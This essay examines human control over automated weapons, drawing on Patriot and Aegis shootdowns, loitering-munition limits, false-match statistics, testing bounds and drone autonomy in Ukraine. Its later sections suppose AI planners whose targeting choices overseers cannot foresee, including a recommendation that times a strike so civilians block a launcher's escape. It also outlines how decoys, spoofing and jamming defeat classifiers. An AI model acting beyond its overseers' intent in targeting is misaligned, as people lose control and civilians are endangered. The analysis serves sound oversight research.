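Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting times to the model in 2008, including the time drones spend in a queue and the delay before an operator notices that one needs help. In their simulation, this reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. Failure to notice was the largest cause of delay, and it lowered the estimate by 36% even when the drones were highly automated and the operator intervened only in exceptional cases. A search drone wastes fuel while it waits for the operator, but a weapon that attacks unless stopped would go ahead with its attack.

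### Patriot in 2003

The Patriot system can fire missiles at aircraft and other missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system built to intercept Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among many other aircraft, where classification errors are more likely. Hawley's early studies for the Army suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, and when Patriot first entered service its users had instructions not to rely on that mode. That changed after 1991, when crews used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles.

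During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles. It could also protect itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars.

#### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, its flight path matched the Patriot system's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The Patriot crew saw the symbol for such a missile on their screen, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query to check whether the object was friendly and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and their missile killed both airmen.

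The crew launched the missile themselves, so this was not simply a case of a weapon firing because nobody stopped it. But they had little beyond the machine's classification on which to base their decision. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed several reasons:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were much broader than the threat from Iraq required.
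- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, which the cockpit did not show.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery.
- The Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at recognising false alarms.

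The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. They could have avoided the mistake without identifying the object. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile, and they had no good way to tell.

US Central Command found no negligence. It concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This fits with the British findings, since a crew can follow every rule and still have too little information to control whom they kill.

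#### The F/A-18

Commanders then tried to add a second check by having batteries leave Patriot in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so the system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, the Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley writes that investigators later attributed the false track to interference between radars or other electronic equipment. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered the launchers to be made ready. By Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either didn't know or had forgotten that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. Once a launcher was ready, the system fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile but found an American F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

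Central Command's summary gives a different impression of what the command post intended. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, it describes staff who had to launch quickly to stop an Iraqi missile. If Hawley is right, an extra safeguard failed because the tactical director, who could delay the shot, did not realise that he was ordering it.

An Army board thought he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch and recommended reprimanding him for not doing so. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias, since the crews had acted as the Army had trained them to.

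#### What the Defense Science Board and Hawley concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every missile Patriot engaged.

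Small error rates become dangerous with a ratio like this. Suppose Patriot had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile only once in every 4,000 sorties. There would have been about ten false alarms and nine real missiles, so an operator who believed every alarm would have been wrong more than half the time. The board similarly noted that with millions of chances for Patriot units to observe friendly aircraft, even very rare failures could lead to a shootdown.

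The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack but not to the conditions in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control, fixing the identification system, and improving how air defence units share information.

Hawley agrees that the Army trusted the system too much, but he is less confident that operators can use more control. He writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated, and that it may be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex system reliably. He wants crews who practise on difficult cases, learn when the system fails, and stay in the job long enough to become expert. The Army added oversight and changed its training after 2003, but in 2017 he reported that similar errors still occurred in tests,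 especially when events did not follow the script.

Requiring approval from higher command can also leave too little time to fire. After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because there was often too little time to ask permission before a ballistic missile arrived. No more Iraqi missiles came, so the restriction was never tested in an attack.

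### USS Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, displays and weapons, but the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire.

The airliner took off from an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. The ship's crew sent warnings and got no answer. One operator detected an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and reported the aircraft as an F-14. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), his equipment may have picked up another aircraft, because he had pointed it at the airfield area and it would follow the airliner only if he adjusted it by hand.

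Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire after learning of the possible threat. In the last half-minute or so before he decided, a crew member reported that the aircraft was descending, as it might if it were attacking. It was actually climbing and had already passed 13,000 feet. Three others on watch also believed it was descending, though the investigation could not establish whether they had reached that belief independently.

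Aegis had collected accurate data. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of the investigation that the system had performed as designed and that nobody had ever claimed it could identify types of aircraft. That contradicts Kahn and colleagues' account of a crew rejecting a correct identification. The record supports the narrower claim that Aegis displayed the correct altitude and people on the ship reported a false one.

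The display may have contributed to the error. Bode and Watts describe how Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. Rogers did not know this. Anyone who asked about the old number would have received accurate data about the American aircraft. Crowe recommended that the large display show whether a contact was ascending or descending, so that officers under fire would not have to work it out from changing numbers.

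Crowe thought the altitude error probably did not change the outcome, given the unanswered warnings, the aircraft's course and the shortage of time. He was not a neutral judge, since he led the armed forces whose conduct he was reviewing. He had also initially told the public that the airliner was diving and outside its normal air corridor. The inquiry found both statements wrong, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

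The nearby frigate USS Sides received the same radar data. Its captain concluded that the aircraft was not behaving like a warplane and did not order an attack. Its specialists recognised the airliner's civilian identification code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired. The comparison is imperfect because the Vincennes was in a gun battle, but it shows that another crew could interpret the same data correctly.

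The two cases therefore call for different remedies. The Patriot crews needed a way to find out their machine was wrong, such as a link to other units or a second identification signal. The Vincennes crew had correct data on where the aircraft was going and needed help understanding it. Giving people more freedom to overrule the software might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have corrected a person's false altitude report.

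Both kinds of failure occurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which also carries Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another after its crew mistook them for Houthi missiles. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's identification system was not working properly, and the people on watch did not know. The Navy's investigators also found that the captain had a poor grasp of the situation and made the wrong decision on the information available to him. A person had ordered the shots, and others could not stop them because their calls to cease fire went unheard or were ignored.

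### Whether air defence has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that decades of air defence have lowered the standard of human control that armed forces accept. Since the 1970s, engineers have automated more of each engagement to keep up with faster threats. Each step left operators with less to do but a harder job when something went wrong. After a disaster, investigators have tended to blame human error and adjust training or tactics, without asking whether the automation was appropriate. Bode and Watts think this has made a minimal human role seem normal, even while diplomats in Geneva discuss how to keep human control meaningful.

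Hawley gives some support to this from inside the US military. He writes that air defence systems have long had to operate under "positive human control", but that officials and developers claim to meet this requirement even when they have little more than "a warm body" at the controls.

The catalogue by Bode and Watts is good evidence that machines have taken over more tasks, but weaker evidence of what armed forces consider acceptable. It relies on public descriptions of equipment, and a system's fastest response time does not show how crews normally use it. The detailed cases are all failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often crews stopped a mistaken shot. Bode and Watts acknowledge that the level of human control is uncertain in one of these cases, the destruction of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014. The Air Force's decision to withhold firing authority from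 Patriot units raised the standard of human control, at least for those units. Bode and Watts have shown that accepted practice can leave supervisors with almost no control over a particular shot, but not that every armed force now considers this enough.

Defenders of these weapons reply that crews control them by choosing when and where to switch them on. Bode and Watts themselves accept that crews must select automatic mode and that the systems work only within set parameters. Puscas quotes a 2020 report in which the Geneva expert group said that effective control need not mean direct manual control, and may come from limits on the weapon and where people use it.

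This defence can succeed even if nobody has time to use a veto. Suppose a captain far out at sea knows that no civilian or friendly aircraft are within range. She expects a missile attack, switches her gun to automatic for ten minutes, and switches it off before her own helicopter returns. The gun can destroy a missile before she could veto the shot, but she has controlled which objects it could encounter. Hawley also accepts that a high degree of automation is necessary against a mass missile attack, because the attack could overwhelm people who tried to supervise each shot too closely.

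The captain's control depends on her knowing what will come within range and being able to switch the gun off before that changes. The Patriot crews in Iraq worked beneath thousands of friendly flights, and the tactical director did not realise what his order would do in automatic mode. A gun that can respond within six seconds is useful against a surprise attack only if it is already on, so a crew who fear one may leave it in automatic mode for hours. Their decision to switch it on then applies to every aircraft that comes within range during those hours, including some they did not expect.

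## Setting a weapon's limits before launch

A crew that leaves an automatic gun on for hours has decided in advance to let it fire at whatever fits its settings. People who launch a loitering munition make the same kind of decision, usually with more choice about the limits. They set the target profile, where and how long the munition may search, and the conditions under which it must abort, and it then acts alone within those limits.

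Suppose the commander whose town is under rocket fire sends a loitering munition to find the launchers. Her staff enter these settings:

- Target: a heavy vehicle with a warm engine and a row of tubes on its back.
- Area: a square ten kilometres on each side.
- Time: two hours from launch.
- Abort: the munition destroys itself if it leaves the square, loses track of its position or runs out of time.

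Nobody will approve the strike or watch it happen, but the commander still has considerable control. If she had wanted to spare the eastern side of the valley, she would have drawn the square to exclude it, and the munition would have stayed out. She can't act on anything she learns after launch, however, so her control depends on how well she can foresee what the munition will encounter during those two hours.

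### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its users

Boulanin and colleagues describe three kinds of control over an autonomous weapon: limits on the weapon itself, control of the surroundings where it operates, and ways for people to supervise it and step in. According to their 2020 study, armed forces already apply at least one of these to every autonomous weapon in service.

Limits on the weapon begin with its target profile, which may combine heat, weight, density, speed, electromagnetic signals and the shape of an object in a picture. A profile that fits only tanks puts civilians at less risk than one that fits lorries, because civilians drive lorries too. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* suggests restricting targets to "military objectives by nature", which would include a tank but not a house that soldiers happen to be using. Programmers can also add a no-strike list of schools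 and hospitals, but the list is only as accurate as the records used to compile it. According to officials, one database still showed the school in Minab as a military facility, so a no-strike list drawn from it would have omitted the school.

Limits on area and duration matter because a munition that flies further and longer encounters more things its users did not expect. Users also need to know the warhead's effects, since a strike just inside the permitted area can kill people just outside it. Designers can add fail-safes that make the weapon stop, return or destroy itself if it malfunctions or crosses a boundary. They also have to choose what it does when it loses contact with its users. Aborting the attack is safer for civilians, but it lets an enemy with a jammer defeat the weapon easily, so an army has a reason to let it continue.

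A navy can control a weapon's surroundings by declaring an area closed to civilian ships and enforcing the closure. On land, soldiers can put up barriers and signs or broadcast warnings. Armed forces already do this around sea mines, anti-vehicle mines and automatic air defences. Keeping civilians away is much harder where people live and work, and fences and signs did not protect them well enough from anti-personnel mines, which the Ottawa Treaty banned in 1997. A farmer who ignores a warning is still a civilian, and Boulanin and colleagues add that clearing an area does not relieve attackers of their legal duties.

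Supervision keeps people involved after launch, although the delay between a user's decision and the weapon's response can range from milliseconds to minutes. It requires enough people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number needed to run robots safely:

people = vehicles + payloads + 1

The extra person is a safety officer. Five drones with one payload each would need 11 people, whereas under the fan-out formula one operator could handle all five. The numbers differ because fan-out measures how much work one person can fit in, while Murphy and Burke asked how many people it takes to watch the targets, the surroundings and the machines at the same time. An army that buys autonomous weapons to save staff is unlikely to welcome a requirement for so many people.

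Boulanin and colleagues think users will have to combine these measures, and that no single combination suits every attack. Users must always be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in the place where they use it, and must exercise their own judgement and intent in the attack. If a weapon attacks only objects, limits on the weapon and its surroundings might be enough without human supervision in some narrow circumstances. They would not be enough for a weapon that attacks people, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment, and the law then protects him.

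Limits set long before an attack can't replace a judgement about the attack itself. If an engineer caps every munition's flight at two hours, the commander who launches one still has to consider whether two hours is safe over a particular valley on market day.

### The specification gap

Limits give a commander control only if they express what she intends. The specification gap is the difference between her intent and what people have told or trained the machine to do.

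The commander wants to destroy launchers that can still fire on the town, without killing civilians. The munition has no setting for that, so her staff use a description of the vehicle instead.

| What the munition meets | Fits the profile? | Would she want to hit it? |
|---|---|---|
| A launcher preparing to fire | Yes | Yes |
| A launcher under a net, with a cold engine | No | Yes |
| A lorry carrying irrigation pipes | Yes | No |
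| A launcher whose crew are surrendering | Yes | No |
| A launcher with a family sheltering beside it | Yes | Probably not |

A better camera might distinguish pipes from launch tubes. The engineers could also narrow the profile to vehicles with their tubes raised to fire, which would spare the lorry but also every launcher on the move.

The surrendering crew are a different problem because the object is a launcher, so an engineer checking the munition's accuracy would count the strike as a success. Making the munition better at recognising launchers would not protect the crew, because the profile contains nothing about surrender. The profile can also stop matching what the commander wants after launch. If the two sides agree a ceasefire an hour into the flight, the commander no longer wants any launcher destroyed, but the munition still has an hour of flight left.

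Soldiers can also choose not to shoot when the law would allow it. Boulanin and colleagues point out that an unsupervised weapon removes this choice, since it fires whenever its sensor data fit the target profile. Engineers might program it to hold fire when it detects a white flag, but they would have to list such cases in advance, while a soldier can show mercy in a situation nobody listed.

### Counting false matches

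A commander can estimate how often a munition will mistake a civilian vehicle for a target:

expected false matches = area × hours × civilian vehicles met per square kilometre per hour × false-match rate

The false-match rate is the share of civilian vehicles that wrongly fit the profile. As an invented example, suppose the munition searches 100 square kilometres for 2 hours, meets 0.5 civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, and wrongly matches 1% of them. It will meet 100 × 2 × 0.5 = 100 civilian vehicles, so the expected number of false matches is 100 × 0.01 = 1.

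A false-match rate of 1% produces an average of one false match per 100 vehicles, but the actual number can vary. Each vehicle has a 99% chance of passing safely, so if the matches are independent, the chance that all 100 do is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The munition therefore has about a 63% chance of making at least one false match.

| Plan | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
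| Original plan | 1 | 63% |
| Half the area and half the time | 0.25 | 22% |
| Roadblocks that keep out nine civilian vehicles in ten | 0.1 | 10% |
| A profile that wrongly matches one civilian vehicle in 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% |

Halving the area and the time also reduces the munition's chance of finding a launcher. Suppose that on the original plan it would meet and recognise one launcher on average, and that it has a single warhead, so it hits whatever it matches first. It then has a 43% chance of hitting a launcher, a 43% chance of hitting a civilian vehicle, and a 14% chance of hitting nothing. With half the area and half the time, the chances of hitting a launcher and of hitting a civilian vehicle both fall to 20%. The commander has put fewer civilians at risk, but any strike is just as likely to be a mistake. If she sends three more munitions to cover the rest of the square and the second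 hour, the total risk to civilians will be higher than on the original plan, because there will be four warheads instead of one.

To make each strike more likely to hit a launcher, she needs a better target profile, fewer civilians in the area, or a search square where launchers are common and traffic is rare. Good intelligence about where launchers are hidden can therefore help more than shortening the weapon's flight.

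The formula leaves out several things. Traffic changes between noon and midnight, and people fleeing the rockets may fill a road that was empty the day before. Mistakes also cluster. If the 100 vehicles travel in ten convoys of ten identical lorries, and the munition treats identical lorries alike, the chance of any false match falls to about 10%, but if one lorry is falsely matched, all ten in its convoy will be. The formula counts an empty lorry the same as a full bus, and it doesn't count a family beside a launcher, because the launcher is a correct match. The false-match rate comes from tests whose conditions may not resemble those in the valley, and an enemy may be trying to raise it.

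The commander may be unable to correct the false-match rate from experience. In *Losing the Loop*, an essay published by the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn that armed forces may judge an attack's results through the same data systems that informed the decision to attack. If the software that mistook a lorry for a launcher also examines pictures of the wreck, it may report a destroyed launcher. The commander's records would then show a false-match rate of zero, and she might feel safe drawing a larger square next time.

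### Behavior that nobody can read off the instructions

People can read a simple target profile and work out what it might wrongly match. Anyone who knows that a munition is set to strike objects with a warm engine and a row of tubes can see that a lorry full of pipes is in danger. When the profile is a learned image classifier, people can no longer predict such errors by reading it.

To train a neural network to recognise launchers, engineers collect and label thousands of pictures of launchers and other vehicles. A training program then adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, until the network's labels agree with the engineers'. The commander still enters "launcher", but those numbers determine which objects the munition will attack, and nobody can read them as a rule for what counts as a launcher. If most of the pictures of launchers showed them on dirt tracks,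 the network might respond partly to the track, as the wolf classifier responded to snow. The munition would then be more likely to attack a farm lorry on a dirt track than one on a road, and the commander couldn't see this from her settings.

Boulanin and colleagues call this "unpredictability by design". It gives more influence to people far from the battle. Annett and Giordano argue that as systems become more autonomous, human authority moves back towards design, programming and authorisation, and spreads across so many people that it becomes harder to say who caused what. The people who chose the training pictures helped define the target profile, perhaps years before the war and without knowing it.

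A language-model planner would leave even more undecided before launch. Language models generate text, and developers can connect one to other software so that it turns a written order into a series of actions. A commander might write "stop the rocket fire by dusk" and leave the planner to choose where to search, which drones to send and what to strike. The planner could carry out that order by attacking the launchers, the bridge they cross or the house where their crews sleep. The commander may have meant only the launchers, and slightly different wording might have produced a different plan.

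Language models also produce false statements that look like facts. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, warns, without reporting an actual case, that an assessment containing such errors could feed into a targeting recommendation that someone approves within seconds.

Engineers can put the most important limits in a short program separate from the learned software. This program could compare the munition's position and the time with the commander's settings, and disarm the warhead outside the square or after two hours, whatever the planner or classifier produced. People could read the program and test it thoroughly. It would give the commander control over where and when the munition can strike, as long as the munition's position readings were right. But inside the square, the choice between a launcher and a lorry would still depend on the classifier.

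### Whether overseers need to know what a machine is aiming at

In an April essay for MIT Technology Review, the cognitive neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues that it is an illusion to think people can intervene in a war fought with artificial intelligence, because nobody fully understands how these systems work inside. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *measure what the machine does not what it means*, describes his central idea as an "intention gap" between what a system calculates and what its overseer can understand before an attack. In terms of control, the argument has four steps:

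1. People control a system only if they can foresee what it will do.
2. To foresee what it will do in a new situation, they have to know what it is aiming at.
3. With advanced AI systems, they cannot find that out.
4. They therefore do not control such systems in new situations, even if they approve every action.

Suppose planning software recommends hitting a launcher at 17:40 instead of immediately, because farm workers' cars will then be blocking the only road out and the launcher cannot escape. The officer approves the target and the time, assuming that the software chose 17:40 for the better light, but would be appalled to learn the real reason.

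The reply rejects the second step. It treats AI systems as statistical machines with error rates and known weaknesses, which engineers can measure without asking what a system intends. A naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk strike needs to know what the missile can do, how it fails and what rules govern its use, but does not need to understand its guidance algorithm. The reply calls for AI systems to become "statistically legible" in the same way, through published tests under realistic and hostile conditions. It also proposes building targeting software from small parts that engineers can test one at a time, such as a program that only checks whether the intelligence on a target is out of date.

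The 17:40 strike supports the reply. If the officer's screen had shown that farm workers would be on the road at that time, the officer could have refused the strike without learning why the software had recommended it. The officer lacked information about the consequences, which a separate program that estimates civilian presence could have supplied.

Maoz's argument is stronger when the situation differs from the tests. Two classifiers could score equally well on the same pictures even though one responds to launch tubes and the other to dirt tracks, if every launcher in those pictures stands on a track. They would behave differently once the munition flew over a farm. From the scores alone, engineers would have to guess which one to use, but they could choose correctly if they knew what each one responded to. Adding pictures of lorries on tracks to the test could also reveal the difference,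 but only if somebody thought to include them.

People can control a weapon's bounded, tested behavior without understanding what causes it, as long as the limits keep the weapon in conditions like those of the tests. A munition that hunts tanks for ten minutes over empty desert may meet that requirement, but a planning system given a day to stop rocket fire from a city almost certainly does not. Boulanin and colleagues similarly argue that users need to understand a weapon well enough to predict what it will do, but do not need deep knowledge of its inner workings. They add that when a complex system fails, people without that deeper knowledge may be unable to work out what it is doing, as has happened to airline pilots.

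Testing small parts separately does not remove this difficulty, because each part might pass its own test and still fail in combination with the others. For example, a program that checks the age of the intelligence and one that estimates civilian harm would both be useless if they took the target's location from the same incorrect record.

Part of the disagreement concerns the word "intention". According to the reply, treating a network as if it had intentions may be a category error, like believing that a thermostat wants the room to be warm. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives this some support. It notes that attributing intentions to animals helps us predict their behavior but doesn't show that they have any, and that researchers have explained goal-directed behavior in bacteria and regenerating tissue without mentioning intentions. But it leaves open whether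 people can monitor the safety of AI agents without attributing intentions to them. Maoz's conclusion about control doesn't depend on the answer, because the overseers of a network that responds to dirt tracks are mistaken about what it will attack even though it has no intention to kill farmers.

The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Good test results could be enough to meet that standard on the reply's view, but not on Maoz's, at least for a weapon that will face situations its testers never tried.

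### What interpretability research can show

Maoz and the reply both value mechanistic interpretability, which is research that tries to work out what computations a neural network performs. According to the reply, researchers have analysed circuits involving attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from one part of a text to another. They have also built dictionaries that link patterns of activity inside a network to what triggers them, and they have automated audits that flag unusual behavior. The reply cites no studies for these claims and does not say that anyone has applied the methods to a weapon.

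Such methods could help with the wolf classifier. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that appears whenever a picture contains snow, suppress it, and run the pictures again. If the network now labelled a dog in the snow as a dog, the researcher would know that snow had caused the mistake. That is better evidence than a test score because the researcher can use it to predict errors in pictures that nobody has tried.

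This evidence is still partial. A search may show that a network responds to snow but miss other mistaken cues, or it may miss them all. The method is most useful to the engineers and inspectors who examine a weapon before it is used in war, but it would not help an officer who has seconds to decide. If the engineers found that the munition's classifier responded to dirt tracks, they could retrain it, and the commander would know to keep her square away from farmland until they had.

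## Why control cannot be guaranteed in combat

A commander may gain control of one flight of a munition if engineers retrain its classifier and she keeps its search area away from farmland. These measures can't guarantee her control of the next flight, over different ground and against an enemy who has watched the first.

In the 1999 Kosovo war, control of one weapon depended on a few seconds of clear video. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) recounts how the crew of an American F-15E launched a guided weapon at coordinates where headquarters expected a Serbian radar, and steered it using video from a sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

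The weapon missed the church because the crew wanted it to, so they had effective control. But haze or a jammed video signal would have taken that control away, and the crew could not have ruled out either before take-off. A guarantee of control has to cover every situation the weapon may meet, including ones nobody has thought of. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, holds that people control such a weapon when they can predict what it will do and correct it when it does something else. They rely on testing to predict its behaviour and on communications to correct it, and an enemy can attack both.

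### What a clean test record can prove

Suppose engineers want to show that a munition attacks the wrong object less than once in 10,000 encounters. They run n independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The rate at which that chance falls to 5% is the upper bound at 95% confidence, and for more than about 30 trials it is close to

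upper bound = 3 ÷ n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting operations without complications. The table applies it to a weapon, with ten trials a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
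| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 month |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 820 years |

If the weapon fails once during testing, the engineers need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000. The weapon may be perfect, but after 3,000 trials without a failure, the engineers still can't tell whether it is perfect or fails once in 5,000 encounters.

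The research organisation RAND worked through the same problem for self-driving cars. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and 32,719 people died on their roads in 2013, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence.

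Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be too high. Scharre argues that it could produce hundreds of mistaken attacks in a campaign with as many chances for error as Patriot had in 2003. When there are too few trials to measure the failure rate, people estimate it, and their role may influence the estimate. Scharre quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost Columbia fewer than 100 missions after Challenger, so the engineers were probably closer.

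Engineers could run 30,000 trials overnight in a simulator, but the bound would describe only the weapon's behavior in the simulator. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that this kind of inference assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Engineers would therefore have to restart the count of trials whenever they retrained the munition's classifier. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that a model can drift from its original behavior as its surroundings change, so a force would have to keep testing it after delivery.

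The assumption can fail without any trickery by the enemy. Near the end of the Gulf War in 1991, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. As *Machine Failing* (2024) explains, a timing error in the software grew while the computer ran, until the system could no longer track incoming missiles precisely. Short trials would have missed this failure, however many were run. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

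Software that plans and carries out a series of actions makes the assumption even harder to meet. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that such systems strain eight assumptions behind established test methods, including that the system stays stable and that parts which work separately will work together. The paper infers this from the systems' properties and has no operational tests to confirm it.

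The 3/n rule limits only what engineers can conclude from test results alone. They may also be able to read the short program that disarms a warhead outside the commander's square and show that it has no path to firing there, which 30,000 flights would not prove. Engineers have no such proof for a learned classifier.

### An enemy who looks for the failures

A test measures how often a weapon fails in situations the testers chose, but in battle the enemy chooses some of the situations. Suppose the launcher classifier fails only when pipes lie on a lorry at a particular angle, which happens by chance once in 50,000 encounters. A series of 30,000 trials has a 55% chance of missing the fault. But once the enemy finds that angle, they can stack pipes that way on every lorry in the valley. The failure rate there then rises from 1 in 50,000 encounters to nearly every encounter, even though the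 software has not changed.

An enemy can find a system's weaknesses by setting out decoys and noting which of them attract munitions, or by recovering a munition that failed to explode and trying pictures on its classifier. *A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026) warns that an adversary can probe for the conditions that testers did not cover, through decoys, spoofed sensors, electronic interference or corrupted training data. Testers who imitate such an enemy will find some of these weaknesses first, but they can't calculate a bound for the ones they miss, because an enemy who adapts does not choose situations at random.

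Ukrainian officials say that electronic warfare often degrades satellite navigation or spoofs it with false signals, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). A false position could defeat even a well-written boundary program, which would compare the wrong coordinates with the correct boundary and leave the warhead armed outside it.

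Ukraine has responded with a drone that compares the roads, rivers and contours below it with stored satellite images. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a similar system from the company KrattWorks that can correct its position when it recognises a crossroads. Such drones depend on what their cameras see instead of on satellite signals, so an enemy may next try to deceive the cameras.

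Evidence for visual deception comes mostly from demonstrations. Researchers can mislead an image classifier with small changes to a picture, and recognition software mistook turtles for rifles in tests designed to fool it. These tests show that the weakness exists, but not how often a soldier with paint and netting could exploit it against a moving drone in poor light.

People fall for decoys too, but they rarely all make the same mistake at once. Scharre argues that this variety protects an army from mass failure, whereas every copy of a weapon has the same faults. He compares four weapons that could use the same radar-seeking sensor. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its crew have chosen, so a faulty sensor has little chance to find anything else. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can hit only one wrong target.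 A reusable drone that needs permission for each shot lets its operator stop it after the first mistake, but one that doesn't need permission could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. An enemy trick that works on one such drone would probably work on the whole fleet.

### Jamming and the last few hundred metres

People can correct a distant weapon only while they can communicate with it. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the weapon uses, so the operator loses the picture, the controls or both. Scharre distinguishes three policies that designers can give a weapon for that situation:

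- Fail-safe: it attacks only targets that people have already authorised, and does not use lethal force to defend itself.
- Fail-dangerous: it may also use limited force in self-defence.
- Fail-deadly: it may attack new targets that it finds by itself.

The war in Ukraine has pushed both armies to give drones more to do after the link to the pilot fails. Pilots fly small attack drones by watching video from an onboard camera. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports that Ukrainian troops now use software that lets such a drone lock on to a target and fly the last few hundred metres alone. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, cites a May report that also places the machine's role in the final several hundred metres. Some evidence also comes from the Russian side. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses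 Russian jamming in new footage* describes video that Russians intercepted from a Ukrainian drone, which shows the drone keeping its lock and continuing after the signal fails.

*Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025) describes a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. The pilot, who calls himself Mex, said he could not have hit it without the extra guidance. If software flies the last 500 metres of such a strike, or 2.5% of the distance, at 20 metres per second, a pilot who has lost the link cannot divert the drone or call off the strike during the final 25 seconds.

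The pilot has still chosen the tank, so this kind of drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition, and its user is in much the same position as the Javelin gunner after firing. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that autonomy is so far limited to particular tasks, such as tracking, navigation and terminal guidance. Russia's Tyuvik drones appear to work similarly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that their developers announced serial production in May 2025 and say the drones strike autonomously after operators have determined the target.

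Bolder claims about autonomy call for more caution. The head of one Ukrainian developer, The Fourth Law, told the BBC that a soldier will eventually press a button and leave the drone to find the target, attack it, assess the damage and fly home, but this is still an aim. The EurAsian Times opinion piece *New Russian Drones “Reshape” Ukraine War; AI-Powered Autonomy Outmaneuvers Kiev’s Defenses* describes machine vision as moving from recognising targets to finding and striking them. Its example is the Artemis-10, which a Russian company unveiled at a forum in October 2025, but a product launch is weak evidence of how a drone performs at the front.

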